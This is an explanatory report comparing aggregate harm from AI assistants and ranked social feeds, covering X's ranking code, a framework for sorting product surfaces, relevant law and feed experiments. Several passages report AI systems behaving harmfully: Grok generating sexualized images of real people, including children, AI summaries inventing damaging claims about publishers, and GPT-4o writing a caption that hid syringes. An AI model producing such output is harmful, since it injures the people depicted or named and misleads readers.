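# Aggregate harm from assistants that answer requests and from feeds that choose content

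## How a feed and an assistant each reach millions of people

A social media feed, such as those on Facebook, TikTok and X, is a stream of items, most of them from other people, that a platform selects and orders for each user. An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, uses a language model to write answers or carry out tasks for a user. A language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. Both feeds and assistants raise the worry that software can harm a population through many small influences, none of which looks objectionable alone.

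Researchers first learned to look for this sort of harm in feeds. Some of their methods also suit assistants, which are now as common, but others fit badly because a feed picks from things people have already posted, while an assistant writes something new in reply to a question.

Assistants now reach enough people for aggregate harm to be a reasonable concern. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers in early December 2026. OpenAI's Adam Fry has put the volume of search-like queries on ChatGPT at roughly one-fifth of Google's, according to *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026). This estimate is less certain than the user counts. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*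 notes that OpenAI has not explained how it made the comparison.

### One post through a feed

X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because outsiders can read how its feed works. The company published the code for its "For You" feed on the code-sharing site GitHub in January 2026 (PPC Land, 2026), and the documentation it released with a May update describes each step (X, 2026).

Suppose a woman in Leeds posts a photo of a flooded street on X, and a man in York who has never heard of her opens the app. X's servers look up whom he follows and what he has recently liked, replied to and shared. They then gather recent posts from accounts he follows and search everyone else's posts for more candidates. For this search, the system represents the man and each post as a list of numbers and retrieves the posts whose numbers best match his. The search finds the flood photo, perhaps because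 he often likes posts about the weather. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts he has already seen, and anything from accounts he has blocked or with words he has muted.

Next comes ranking, which means scoring the candidates and ordering them by score. A model estimates the probability that the man will take each of fifteen actions on each post. Most of these are signs of interest, such as liking, replying, reposting, or lingering on the post. A few are signs of annoyance, such as blocking the author or reporting the post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

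score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

Welcome actions have positive weights and unwelcome ones have negative weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like counts 1, a reply counts 10 and a block counts −50. The man has an 8% chance of liking the flood photo, a 1% chance of replying and a 0.02% chance of blocking its author, so the photo scores 0.08 + 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.17. Another post insults the city council over its drains. He is less likely to like it (4%) and more likely to block its author (0.2%), but he is also more likely to reply (4%), so it scores 0.04 + 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.34 and ranks above the photo. This can happen without anyone at the company preferring insults, because the weights favour replies and the insult is more likely to draw one.

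The system then lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the man doesn't follow. It sorts the remaining posts, keeps the top ones, removes any that are spam, violent or gory, and sends the rest to his phone.

His reactions then affect what he and others see. If he replies to the insult, the reply joins the history that the model uses to make its next predictions about him. If he reposts it, the insult becomes a candidate for his followers' feeds, and their reactions enter their own histories. A post that does well in each round can spread from a few hundred readers to millions. This is usually called amplification, meaning the extra exposure an item gets from ranking compared with a baseline such as time order. A claim of amplification is meaningful only if it specifies the baseline.

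### One question through an assistant

For *Push me, pull you*, Shah, Makri and colleagues (2026) interviewed or observed twenty people who use language models to look things up. One of them, in the United States on a student visa, wanted to use cryptocurrency to move money from an Indian bank account to an American one to pay for education. This person had found conflicting and "shady" advice online and thought no keywords would find an article on Google about that exact situation, so they asked ChatGPT.

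An assistant product usually adds other text to a question like this before passing it to the model. It adds a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions on matters such as tone and forbidden subjects. It may also add memory, meaning stored facts or past conversations, and passages from a web search. OpenAI opened web search to all logged-in free users in December 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported. The model receives the question and everything added to it as one long text.

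The assistant then writes the reply a fragment of a word at a time. The model computes a probability for every possible next fragment, the software picks one of the likely ones and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. A reply of a few hundred words takes several hundred rounds. The choice of fragment usually involves some chance, so two people who type the same question will often get different wording. But both replies come from the same model, so the substance may well be the same.

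Only one person reads the assistant's answer. The student in the example concluded that cryptocurrency was legally complex and not worth the time, and gave up on it. That may have been the right decision. The exchange left no public trace, with no count of likes and no second reader to object. Companies can use people's ratings of answers to train later models, so assistants also have a feedback loop, but it is slow and does not show the student's answer to anyone else.

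According to Tech Digest, a working paper by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard analysed 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to July 2025. Information-seeking, practical guidance and writing made up 77% of use, and the share of conversations that sought information rose from 14% to 24% in the last year of the data.

### Pull and push

The student asked and the system responded. That is pull delivery. In push delivery, the system shows or sends something the user did not ask for at that moment. (Shah and colleagues borrow the same two words from the study of migration, where they stand for reasons to leave one place and reasons to settle in another. That is a different use.)

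A feed counts as push even though the man in York opened the app himself. X's diagram of the process starts with a "feed request", which identifies the user but contains no question. The system works out what to show from that user's history.

Pull is the much older arrangement on the web, since search engines have always worked this way, and they still handle more traffic than assistants. TechRadar's *Google should be worried* used 2025 figures to put Google at about 14 billion searches a day and ChatGPT at 2.5 billion prompts. A search engine ranks pages only after somebody types a query, so a system can rank content without pushing it. Early push services included PointCast, which in the 1990s sent news and share prices to idle office computers and displayed them as a screensaver. Many current products combine pull and push, and some assistants now start work or contact people without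 a new request.

### How small effects add up

Aggregate harm appears across many outputs or many people, and nobody can detect it by judging outputs one at a time. Suppose, with invented rates, that 5% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, or 60 million people, ask about a symptom in a given week. Suppose also that the answers are accurate but tend to mention seeing a doctor in the last line instead of the first, and that this leads one reader in 2,000 to put off a visit. Then 30,000 people put off a visit that week, and at that rate the total passes 1.5 million in a year.

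No reader could notice an effect of one in 2,000, and it would be hard to detect in an experiment. If 10% of people with such symptoms delay anyway, the answers raise the figure to 10.05%. A trial comparing two groups of users would need more than five million people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that increase.

Repetition also multiplies the effect on a single person. Search Engine Journal reported that 700 million weekly users were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 messages each, which is more than 1,300 a year. If one message in a hundred touches some political question, a person gets about thirteen answers a year on the subject. If each answer moves the person's opinion by a tenth of a point on a hundred-point scale, always in the same direction, the total for the year is 1.3 points. The total might be smaller, because opinions drift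 back and later answers may have no further effect.

This arithmetic is easy to misuse because multiplying by a billion makes any effect look enormous. It also applies equally to benefits. If the same answers persuaded one reader in 1,000 to see a doctor sooner, they would do more good than harm. Nudges in opposite directions can also cancel out. If half of the political answers leaned one way and half the other, average opinion would stay roughly where it was. The multiplication is a reason to measure small effects, but it doesn't show whether they exist or in which direction they go.

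It does establish a limit on per-item review, which means judging each post or answer by itself against a rule. A reviewer who reads one of the symptom answers finds it accurate and polite, and sees that it mentions a doctor. Even a strict rule that blocked any answer with more than a 1% chance of causing a delay would pass this one, whose chance is 0.05%. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch it would presumably block many useful answers too. Millions of people got the same advice in the same part of the answer, but a reviewer can't see that from any single answer.

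One of the conversations Shah and colleagues recorded follows the same pattern. A participant asked ChatGPT whether raising interest rates really curbs inflation. The participant felt that the reply had confirmed an existing suspicion of the banks, and came away thinking "the situation is worse than I thought", although the reply did not say that raising rates fails to curb inflation. A reviewer checking the reply for false statements could easily have passed it.

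Reviewing posts one at a time misses problems in feeds for a similar reason. X's final filter looks for spam, violence and gore, and an insult to the council is none of these. A human moderator would probably allow the insult and would certainly allow the flood photo. Any harm would come from the proportions, through the effect on a city's conversation when the ranking puts insults above photos for everybody, every day. Most of the ranking process doesn't account for proportions either. X designed its model to score each post independently of the other candidates, and the step that holds back repeated authors is one of the few that depends on the mix of posts.

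### The analogy and where it may fail

The case for treating assistants as the next social media is strong, starting with their scale. ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years, while Facebook took eight and a half to reach its first billion, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. ChatGPT was also faster by the count in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), which gives Facebook only six years. That figure fits if counting starts in 2006, when Facebook opened to the general public.

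A handful of companies also dominate both markets. Fortune (2026) cites Apptopia data showing that ChatGPT had 45.3% of the chatbot app market in early 2026 and Gemini had 25.2%. Their combined share had fallen from 84% in January 2025 to about 70%, so the market is still concentrated, but less than it was. Both kinds of product adapt to the individual. A feed uses what someone has clicked on, and an assistant uses memory and the conversation so far. The companies behind both also benefit when people come back. Feeds make money mainly from advertising. Faisal estimates that only about one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users pays, so OpenAI has a reason to turn the rest into subscribers or make money from them in another way.

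Against all this stand three differences, and how much each one matters is still to be tested.

The most obvious difference is that the user starts the exchange with an assistant. Someone who asks about a bank transfer gets an answer about a bank transfer, so an assistant has far less room than a feed to steer them towards subjects they didn't have in mind. Asking might also make people more trusting. Several people in Shah and colleagues' study went to assistants because they distrusted search results and social media, and they took the assistant to be neutral. The study had only twenty participants, twelve of them from the researchers' own networks, so it doesn't establish how common such people are.

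Feeds and assistants also differ in whether they select their output or write it. An insult posted on X has an author, who wrote it before the platform ranked it and who can delete it or take responsibility for it. The platform only chooses who sees it. An assistant's company is responsible for much more, because its model produced the wording, the emphasis and the omissions. The company also has more power to change them, since a new system prompt can alter every later answer.

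Feeds and assistants would cause harm in different ways, and this difference has the largest consequences for measurement. On a feed, investigators would look for amplification, which occurs when a post, or a kind of post, reaches more people than it would have under some baseline. They can count a post's views, and the platform can take it down. An assistant's answer normally has one reader, so there are no views to count and taking it down would achieve nothing. If the symptom answers do damage, they do it because sixty million separately written replies mention the doctor only in the last line. Investigators would therefore look for what researchers would call correlated answers, meaning answers to different people that resemble each other, or are wrong together, more often than the answers of independent advisers would be. Sixty million people asking their own doctors, relatives and neighbours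 would also get some bad advice, but it would be bad in many different ways.

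## Sorting a product by who asks, who chooses, who writes and who sees

Most large products could cause harm both through amplification and through correlated answers, so an investigator first has to work out where in the product each could happen. X has a ranked feed, a search box, notifications, a private chat window for Grok (the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI), and a way of calling Grok into a public thread. "Is X a feed or an assistant?" has no good answer. The better unit is the surface, meaning one place in a product where output reaches a user. An investigator can list the surfaces, take a typical output from each, and put four questions to it:

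1. Who started the exchange?
2. Who chose the subject?
3. Who wrote the content?
4. Does one person see it, or do many?

An exchange is pull if the user starts it and push if the system does. With push, it matters how often the system starts an exchange, because users can't limit their exposure simply by not asking.

Asking who chose the subject reveals steering, which can happen even when the user starts the conversation. Someone who asks how to cut a heating bill may get three sentences on insulation and a fourth on a green-energy loan they hadn't thought of.

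Outputs are more likely to share a mistake when a single model writes them than when many people do. People's posts usually contain different mistakes, at least until ranking favours posts that make the same one.

The size of the audience affects how investigators can find harm. Private answers leave no public trace, so investigators must sample conversations or send test questions to the system.

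| Surface | Who started it? | Who chose the subject? | Who wrote it? | One viewer or many? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked feed | The system | The system, from the user's history | Mostly other users | Many |
| Web search | The user | The user; the engine orders the pages | The owners of the pages | Many, across searches |
| AI summary above search results | The user searched; the engine added the summary | The user | A model, drawing on web pages | One searcher, though others with the same query may get similar text |
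| Private chat answer | The user | Mostly the user | A model | One |
| Suggested follow-up question | The system | The system, within the conversation | A model | One |
| Public Grok reply on X | The person who tagged Grok; nobody else asked | The person who tagged Grok | A model | Many |
| Feed of generated video | The system | The system for the viewer; often a user for the video | A model, usually from a user's prompt | Many |

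### The hard cases

AI search summaries are a mild example of a mixed surface. When someone types a query into Google, Google often puts an AI Overview, a short text written by a model, above the search results. The searcher chose the subject but didn't ask for a summary. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* that a single response hides choices about which views to include, whereas a list of search results usually displays a range of sources. A summary also hides these choices, although the links underneath it reduce the effect.

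A German case shows why authorship matters. Google's AI summaries had tied two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps, according to Techdirt's *liability* page. The Regional Court of Munich found that the AI had confused them with other companies and made connections that appeared in none of the linked sources. It issued a temporary injunction against Google because it considered the summaries Google's own content, not just a list of results. A reviewer who checked every linked page would have missed the false claims, because they appeared only in the summaries.

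Suggested follow-up questions are harder to sort, because tapping one looks like pull. Ghosh and colleagues note that chatbots often ask questions that offer the user several possible next steps. Suppose a man types one question about back pain, then taps five suggestions in a row and ends up comparing standing desks. The log records six requests from him, but the system proposed five of the subjects. He could have typed something else, but he was choosing from a menu that the system wrote, which is much closer to scrolling a feed than to asking a question. A company can measure this easily if it records which messages users typed and which they tapped.

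The hardest cases involve content that a system makes on request and a feed then spreads. Anyone on X can tag Grok under a post, and Grok's reply appears in public beneath it. The person who tagged Grok gets an answer from an assistant, but everyone else sees the reply as another post. A single model therefore writes all these replies, and a feed spreads them. When xAI's changes to Grok's system prompt went wrong in 2025, strangers saw the bad replies at once. An advantage of public replies is that other readers can spot a bad one and object to it.

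Image generation made the possible harm more serious. Around the turn of 2026, Grok would produce images of real people, including children, in bikinis or otherwise stripped down without their consent, as Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) recounts. Users could call Grok under a person's own post to make such an image. Lawsuits against xAI followed, and xAI sued a user. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a federal judge in California has refused to pause a proposed class action by women depicted in the images. The four questions fit this case imperfectly because they sort what reaches viewers, and the worst harm here fell on the person in the picture, who hadn't asked for the image and may not have seen it.

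Sorting each exposure instead of each item accounts for the viewers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Grok produces 1,000 outputs in some period. 900 are private answers with one reader each, and 100 are public replies that 500 people each see, including the person who asked. Private chat then makes up 90% of outputs. But there are 50,900 exposures, 900 private and 50,000 public, and 49,900 of them (98%) went to people who hadn't asked for anything. Both percentages are correct, but the second is the relevant one for anyone worried about what the public sees without asking.

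Feeds of generated video take this further because a model makes nearly everything in them. In September 2025, OpenAI launched its Sora app and Meta launched Vibes, a feed in its Meta AI app. Both showed short videos that people had mostly made by typing prompts. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, while Meta had begun testing Vibes as a separate app. The person who writes a prompt is using an assistant, and the person who watches the video is using a feed. An investigator would have to look for amplification, as on TikTok, and also for sameness across the videos, because thousands of apparent creators may be using the same model.

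An ordinary feed can also include a model's writing without being a feed of generated content, as when a platform uses a model to caption users' pictures. In *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2025), Herlihy, Xi and colleagues at Pinterest, the image-sharing site, tested this kind of captioning. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, a photograph of used syringes and told it to keep a positive tone where possible. It wrote a cheerful caption about keeping communities clean and green that didn't mention the syringes. Without the instruction about tone, it described the litter accurately. The researchers call this "sanitization" and warn that automated checks are more likely to pass such a caption when they read it without the picture. A user's photo with a platform's caption therefore needs two entries under "who wrote it?".

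### How the law draws similar lines

Legislators and judges have needed to sort the same surfaces, and they have generally relied on one or two of the four questions.

The European Union's main law on online platforms is the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022). Article 3(s), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3)*, defines a "recommender system" as a fully or partly automated system that an online platform uses to suggest specific information to users or prioritise it, including "as a result of a search initiated by the recipient of the service". The definition therefore applies whether or not the user started the exchange. TikTok's search box and For You page are both recommender systems, and the company must explain the main parameters of each in its terms.

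However, the definition covers only systems "used by an online platform", which the Act defines as a service that stores information for its users and disseminates it to the public. A private chat answer goes to one person, so the definition probably doesn't cover it, however much the assistant selects and orders the content. It does cover the ranking of public Grok replies on X. The Act's separate definition of an online search engine covers services that search the web and return results "in any format", which seems a better fit for an assistant that searches the web.

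In *Between Search and Platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that ChatGPT should count as a hybrid of search engine and platform because it performs core search functions and stores users' inputs and the custom versions of ChatGPT they build. The classification matters because the Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks from their services as a whole. This duty comes closest to addressing aggregate harm of all the duties in these laws.

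New York law can exempt search results that EU law counts as recommendations. The state's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act restricts "addictive feeds" and night-time notifications for minors unless a parent consents. Inside Privacy reports that the state attorney general released the final rules on July 28, 2026, and that the Act takes effect on January 25, 2027. The definition in the New York State Senate's *Section 1500 Definitions* covers services that recommend, select or prioritise multiple pieces of "media generated or shared by users" based on information about the user or the user's device. However, a service may show a minor media that the minor expressly and unambiguously requested, or media that it selected only in response to a specific search.

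A chat answer would fall outside the New York definition for three separate reasons. A model wrote it, it usually arrives alone, and the user asked for it. It is less clear whether the definition covers generated video. A clip that a teenager made with a prompt and then posted is arguably user-generated media. If a company filled a feed with clips from its own model, without any users involved, the wording might not cover it, although the feed could be just as hard to stop watching. The rules also apply only where at least 20% of a product's user traffic interactions come from personalised feeds, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Becomes First State to Restrict Addictive Social Media Features* (2026). An assistant with a small feed could stay below that threshold.

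In the United States, the argument has been about who wrote the content. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, on Tushnet's blog (2026), quotes the definition of such a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A service is therefore protected when it only carries a post, but may not be if it helped write it.

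Ranking is hard to classify as either carrying content or writing it. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, the family of a student who died in the 2015 Paris attacks argued that Google was liable because YouTube had recommended Islamic State videos. The Supreme Court decided the case in 2023 without settling how far Section 230 protects recommendations. At oral argument, Justice Neil Gorsuch observed that AI now generates poetry and polemics, and suggested that this goes beyond picking or digesting other people's content and would not be protected. His remark is not binding, but many later commentators have also drawn the line between selecting content and writing it.

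In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court let claims proceed against TikTok after its For You page showed a "Blackout Challenge" video to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting the challenge. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) explains the court's reasoning that a feed curated by an algorithm can be the platform's own product. The judges added in a footnote that TikTok might have looked more like a mere repository if the girl had found the video by searching, which is the same distinction as that between pull and push. A New York appeals court rejected this approach in *Patterson v. Meta* in 2025 and held that recommendation algorithms remain protected editorial functions.

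Two rulings of March 24, 2026 isolate the effect of authorship unusually well because the same judge made both, about the same kind of fraud. Scammers had used Facebook ads to inflate the price of Chinese penny stocks. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Facebook's algorithms had amplified the ads, and they lost under Section 230. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tool had generated some of the false text and images. The judge rejected Meta's Section 230 defence, writing that the language "is still the creation of Meta" even if the scammers inspired it. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* on Eric Goldman's blog (2026) reports that the judge still dismissed the Bouck case in June, because federal securities law ruled out claims of that type under state law.

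Under the reasoning in Bouck, a chat answer is the company's own content and Section 230 doesn't protect it. Anderson supports the same conclusion, since a company responsible for choosing a video is surely responsible for composing a paragraph. Reason's *Does Section 230 Protect AI* reports that Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, has said it protects a service only if the service didn't contribute to creating the content. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* describes an opposing argument by a scholar named Arias that all of a model's content ultimately comes from third parties, so the platform can't be the speaker. That argument is hard to reconcile with cases like the one in Munich, where the damaging claim appeared in none of the sources.

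Courts have rarely had to decide this question, because most chatbot cases have gone ahead without a Section 230 defence. One legal explanation is that companies doubt it would work. An expert told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, had not raised the defence in the suit over the death of Sewell Setzer, a teenage user. The company and Google argued instead that the chatbot's output was free speech. According to Brittain (2025), the judge replied that they had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, and let the case continue.

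Courts have likewise applied ordinary law to defamation suits. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable reader would have taken the output as fact. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck pursue his suit against Google over false accusations of sexual assault made by Bard, an earlier Google chatbot. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the judge called AI defamation "a new frontier" but relied on existing precedents at that stage. Defamation law can cover a private answer because a false statement needs only one reader besides its target. But it deals with one statement about one person at a time, so it would do nothing about sixty million accurate symptom answers that mention the doctor too late.

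Courts have also considered who chose the subject. California restricts personalised feeds for minors, and Meta, TikTok and Google challenged the law, arguing that curating a feed is their own expression. In August 2026 Judge Edward Davila disagreed and compared the feeds to "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) notes that the companies have appealed. The comparison seems too generous to the feeds because, unlike a mirror, they weight what they show. The man in York saw an insult above a flood photo because the weights favoured replies. The case also shows why a company's legal description of a surface is poor evidence of how it works, since a platform benefits from calling its feed other people's content under Section 230 and its own speech under the First Amendment.

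### Common sorting errors

An app whose main window is a chat box may also suggest questions, send notifications and prepare a daily brief. Each of these needs its own row in the table, so labelling the whole product "pull" is a mistake. Herlihy and colleagues also classify by task, dividing the work inside a single recommender into pull-oriented and push-oriented tasks. Their push category is wider than the one here, since it includes background work such as labelling images, which no user sees directly. Social networks need separate rows too, because labelling everything on X "push" would put its search box in the same row as its For You feed.

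People also confuse the use of AI with authorship by AI. X's feed relies on a large model that predicts likes and replies but doesn't write anything, while Grok writes text. A complaint that "the AI showed me this" could be about either one. X would fix the feed by changing the ranking weights, while xAI would fix Grok by changing the model or its instructions.

Another error is to classify a product by its design after its use has changed. A chat window built for typed questions may get half its messages from tapped suggestions a year later, but the table would still list users as choosing the subject. Logs that record how each message began can show whether this has happened. If the logs don't record that, the entry should be "unknown", and starting to record it is an easy first fix.

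## Deciding which findings about feeds apply to assistants

Research on feeds applies directly to any part of a product that works like a feed. A finding applies to the other parts only if whatever caused it is also present there. The usual account of how feeds do harm has four causal links, and most findings concern only one or two of them.

Posts compete for a limited number of slots. Even after a platform has selected the posts eligible for one user, there are usually far more than that user has time to view, as a guide to feed algorithms from the Knight First Amendment Institute explains. Ranking favours posts likely to draw reactions. Creators notice which of their posts do well and make more like them, and platforms sometimes encourage them. TikTok, for example, has at times guaranteed creators a minimum number of views to keep them posting. Many people also see the same post along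 with its likes and replies, and form an impression of what everyone else thinks.

The insult about the council's drains could pass through all four links. It draws replies, so the feed shows it instead of the flood photo. Its author then writes another insult, and readers who see hundreds of angry replies conclude that the whole city is furious.

Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues (2026), in *Addictive Platform Design*, use a mathematical model to explain why a platform might allow harmful but engaging content. It keeps people on the platform longer, which sells more advertising, but it also drives away users who take the harm into account. A platform without competitors therefore shows a lot of this content when few users consider the harm. The model shows why a platform could have this incentive, but experiments are needed to measure how much ranking changes people.

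### What the feed experiments found

The best-known experiments took place during the 2020 US election, when Meta worked with outside academics. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. But after three months, their political knowledge, views on issues and dislike of the other party (affective polarization) had not changed significantly.

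Ranking may have a political effect even though earlier results seem to show none. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for those results. In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a time-ordered one. The researchers randomly assigned active American users to one or the other for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand and the rest the time-ordered one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching ranking on and off separately.

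Switching ranking on moved users' opinions to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the time-ordered feed, those who switched to the ranked feed were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching ranking off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes, which is similar to what was found at Meta.

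Gauthier and colleagues trace the difference to the accounts people followed. X's ranking favoured conservative activists, and some people who saw the activists' posts began to follow them. Those posts would then have kept appearing in a time-ordered feed. If Facebook worked the same way, the 2020 study switched ranking off after it had already changed whom people followed. This is plausible but unproven. The switching-on result comes from about 1,200 people who had chosen the time-ordered feed, and they may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

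Other experiments changed the position of particular kinds of post. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, had 1,256 X users install a browser extension in the summer of 2024. A language model flagged political posts that expressed several kinds of partisan hostility or antidemocratic sentiment, which made up about a tenth of what participants saw. For a week, the extension moved these posts down the feed for some people and added more of them for others.

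People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers say each change is about as large as three years of the long-run rise in American polarization. That comparison makes a two-degree change sound bigger than it is, and we can't tell from the study whether the change lasted. The 95% confidence interval for the warming effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be tiny.

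Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and longer test, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. They tried five alternative rankings, which mostly promoted constructive posts or ones likely to appeal to both parties. In the pooled results, the rankings reduced affective polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by 1.5 degrees. They found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or empathy for the other side.

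The experiments conflict on affective polarization. It changed when researchers targeted particular kinds of post, but not when they switched the whole ranking on or off. This may be because switching to chronological order changes many things at once. On Facebook, it reduced incivility but increased untrustworthy content, and the two effects might have cancelled out.

The experiments also differ on what ranking promotes. Ranking increased political content on X and reduced it on Facebook and Instagram. For the eight weeks around the 2024 election, 2,000 people on the social network Bluesky used feeds that researchers had built. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that ranking for engagement increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared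 with showing posts in time order. Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate political ones. Both findings could be true, because political posts in general drew more engagement than other posts, so ranking for engagement would promote hostile political posts along with moderate ones.

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, dispute the common beliefs that the average person sees much problematic content and that algorithms are largely responsible for it. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) supports them on the first point. It found that average users saw relatively little from sources that repeatedly published misinformation, and that an experiment that cut this exposure by about 70% had no measurable effect on numerous outcomes. Any warning about assistants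 that is based on feeds should account for how small most of the measured effects are.

Each experiment also changed the feeds of a few thousand people at most and left everyone else's the same, so creators had no reason to post differently. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have larger effects, partly because it would alter what creators gain from each kind of post, but no experiment here tests that. On Bluesky, participants' own posting didn't change significantly, but that shows how readers respond to a different feed, not how creators respond to different rewards. The creator link, which may be the most important of the four, has the least experimental support.

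### Trying the links on a chat answer

ChatGPT may have answered the student's question about moving money with cryptocurrency without searching the web. If so, it didn't choose among existing posts, as a feed does. It still selected some points over others, but the points it left out were never written, so nobody can count them as an investigator might count posts that a feed ranked low.

The student's reaction also couldn't spread the answer the way a reply on X can spread an insult. At most, a rating might influence a later model, and companies have commercial reasons to train assistants that people enjoy using.

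On Bluesky, people with the engagement-ranked feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, and they misjudged how inappropriate others found toxic posts. An assistant's private answer has no likes or angry replies from which users could draw such conclusions. An assistant could still mislead people who asked about public opinion, but that would be an ordinary error in an answer.

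So we can infer almost nothing about the effects of chat answers from the sizes of the feed effects. A two-degree change from moving hostile posts doesn't help predict how a paragraph about interest rates will affect its reader. But the study designs are worth copying, especially the separate tests of switching on and switching off. Suppose researchers take an assistant away from people who have used it for two years and find that their opinions stay the same. The assistant might never have affected them, or it might have changed their opinions long ago. To find out which, researchers would also need to give the assistant to people who haven't used one.

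When an assistant searches the web, publishers can compete for its citations as they compete for slots in a feed. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) found that a small ChatGPT model with web search consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three. It cited 44% of the pages that its search ranked first, but only 3.5% of those ranked eleventh to twentieth.

### Publishers who write for citation

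Many publishers already compete for places in assistants' answers, and an industry called generative engine optimization advises them. A common tactic is for a company to publish a "best of" list that ranks its own product first. According to Truelogic's summary of an article in The Atlantic, the project-management company ClickUp has published nearly 300 such lists.

The available counts come from businesses with an interest in the subject. Peec AI, which sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers, examined 232,000 citations of lists in the software-review niche between December 2025 and February 2026. About 11% went to lists whose publisher had put its own product first, though the figure for ChatGPT was 3.6%. Peec found no sign that the assistants were correcting this over the twelve weeks. The marketing agency Seer Interactive found that ChatGPT's citations of lists fell by 30% from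 December to January. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Seer's figure is for ChatGPT alone and Peec's covers six platforms.

A creator link like the one on feeds also requires that publishers be able to learn what works. Chen and Koudas provide the best evidence on this. Over 90 days in mid-2026, they collected 158,099 answers to commercial questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, with 468,037 citations in total. In their larger dataset, which covered home internet service in the United States, pages with a block of frequently asked questions received 18% more citations than pages without one, which seems to support the industry's advice.

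But popular websites use these blocks more often, and assistants cite popular websites more for other reasons. When Chen and Koudas compared pages within the same website, the advantage disappeared. Pages with the block got 3.4% fewer citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Summary boxes, author details and markup for search engines also lost their apparent benefit. But a page whose best paragraph matched a person's question one standard deviation more closely received about 15% more citations.

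Even so, page features explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages of the same website. How often ChatGPT's search retrieved a page and how high it ranked the page explained 32%. Search results also vary because the model rewrites its queries each time. When the researchers asked the same question twice on the same day, the two sets of cited pages overlapped by only 15%. A publisher who rewrites a page and gains two citations therefore learns very little about whether the rewrite helped, while a person posting on X can see within hours that an insult did better than a photo.

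These findings are associations, and they come from small models that the researchers accessed through the companies' APIs, so the consumer apps may behave differently. All the questions were commercial, so the figures may not hold for medical or political questions, where the consequences could be worse.

A citation also brings few visitors to the source. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) cites an analysis of 68,879 Google searches in which about 1% of users who saw an AI summary clicked a source it cited, while 15% of those who saw no summary clicked an ordinary result. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) warns that publishers who lose traffic may write less or stop, whereas feeds encourage them to write more.

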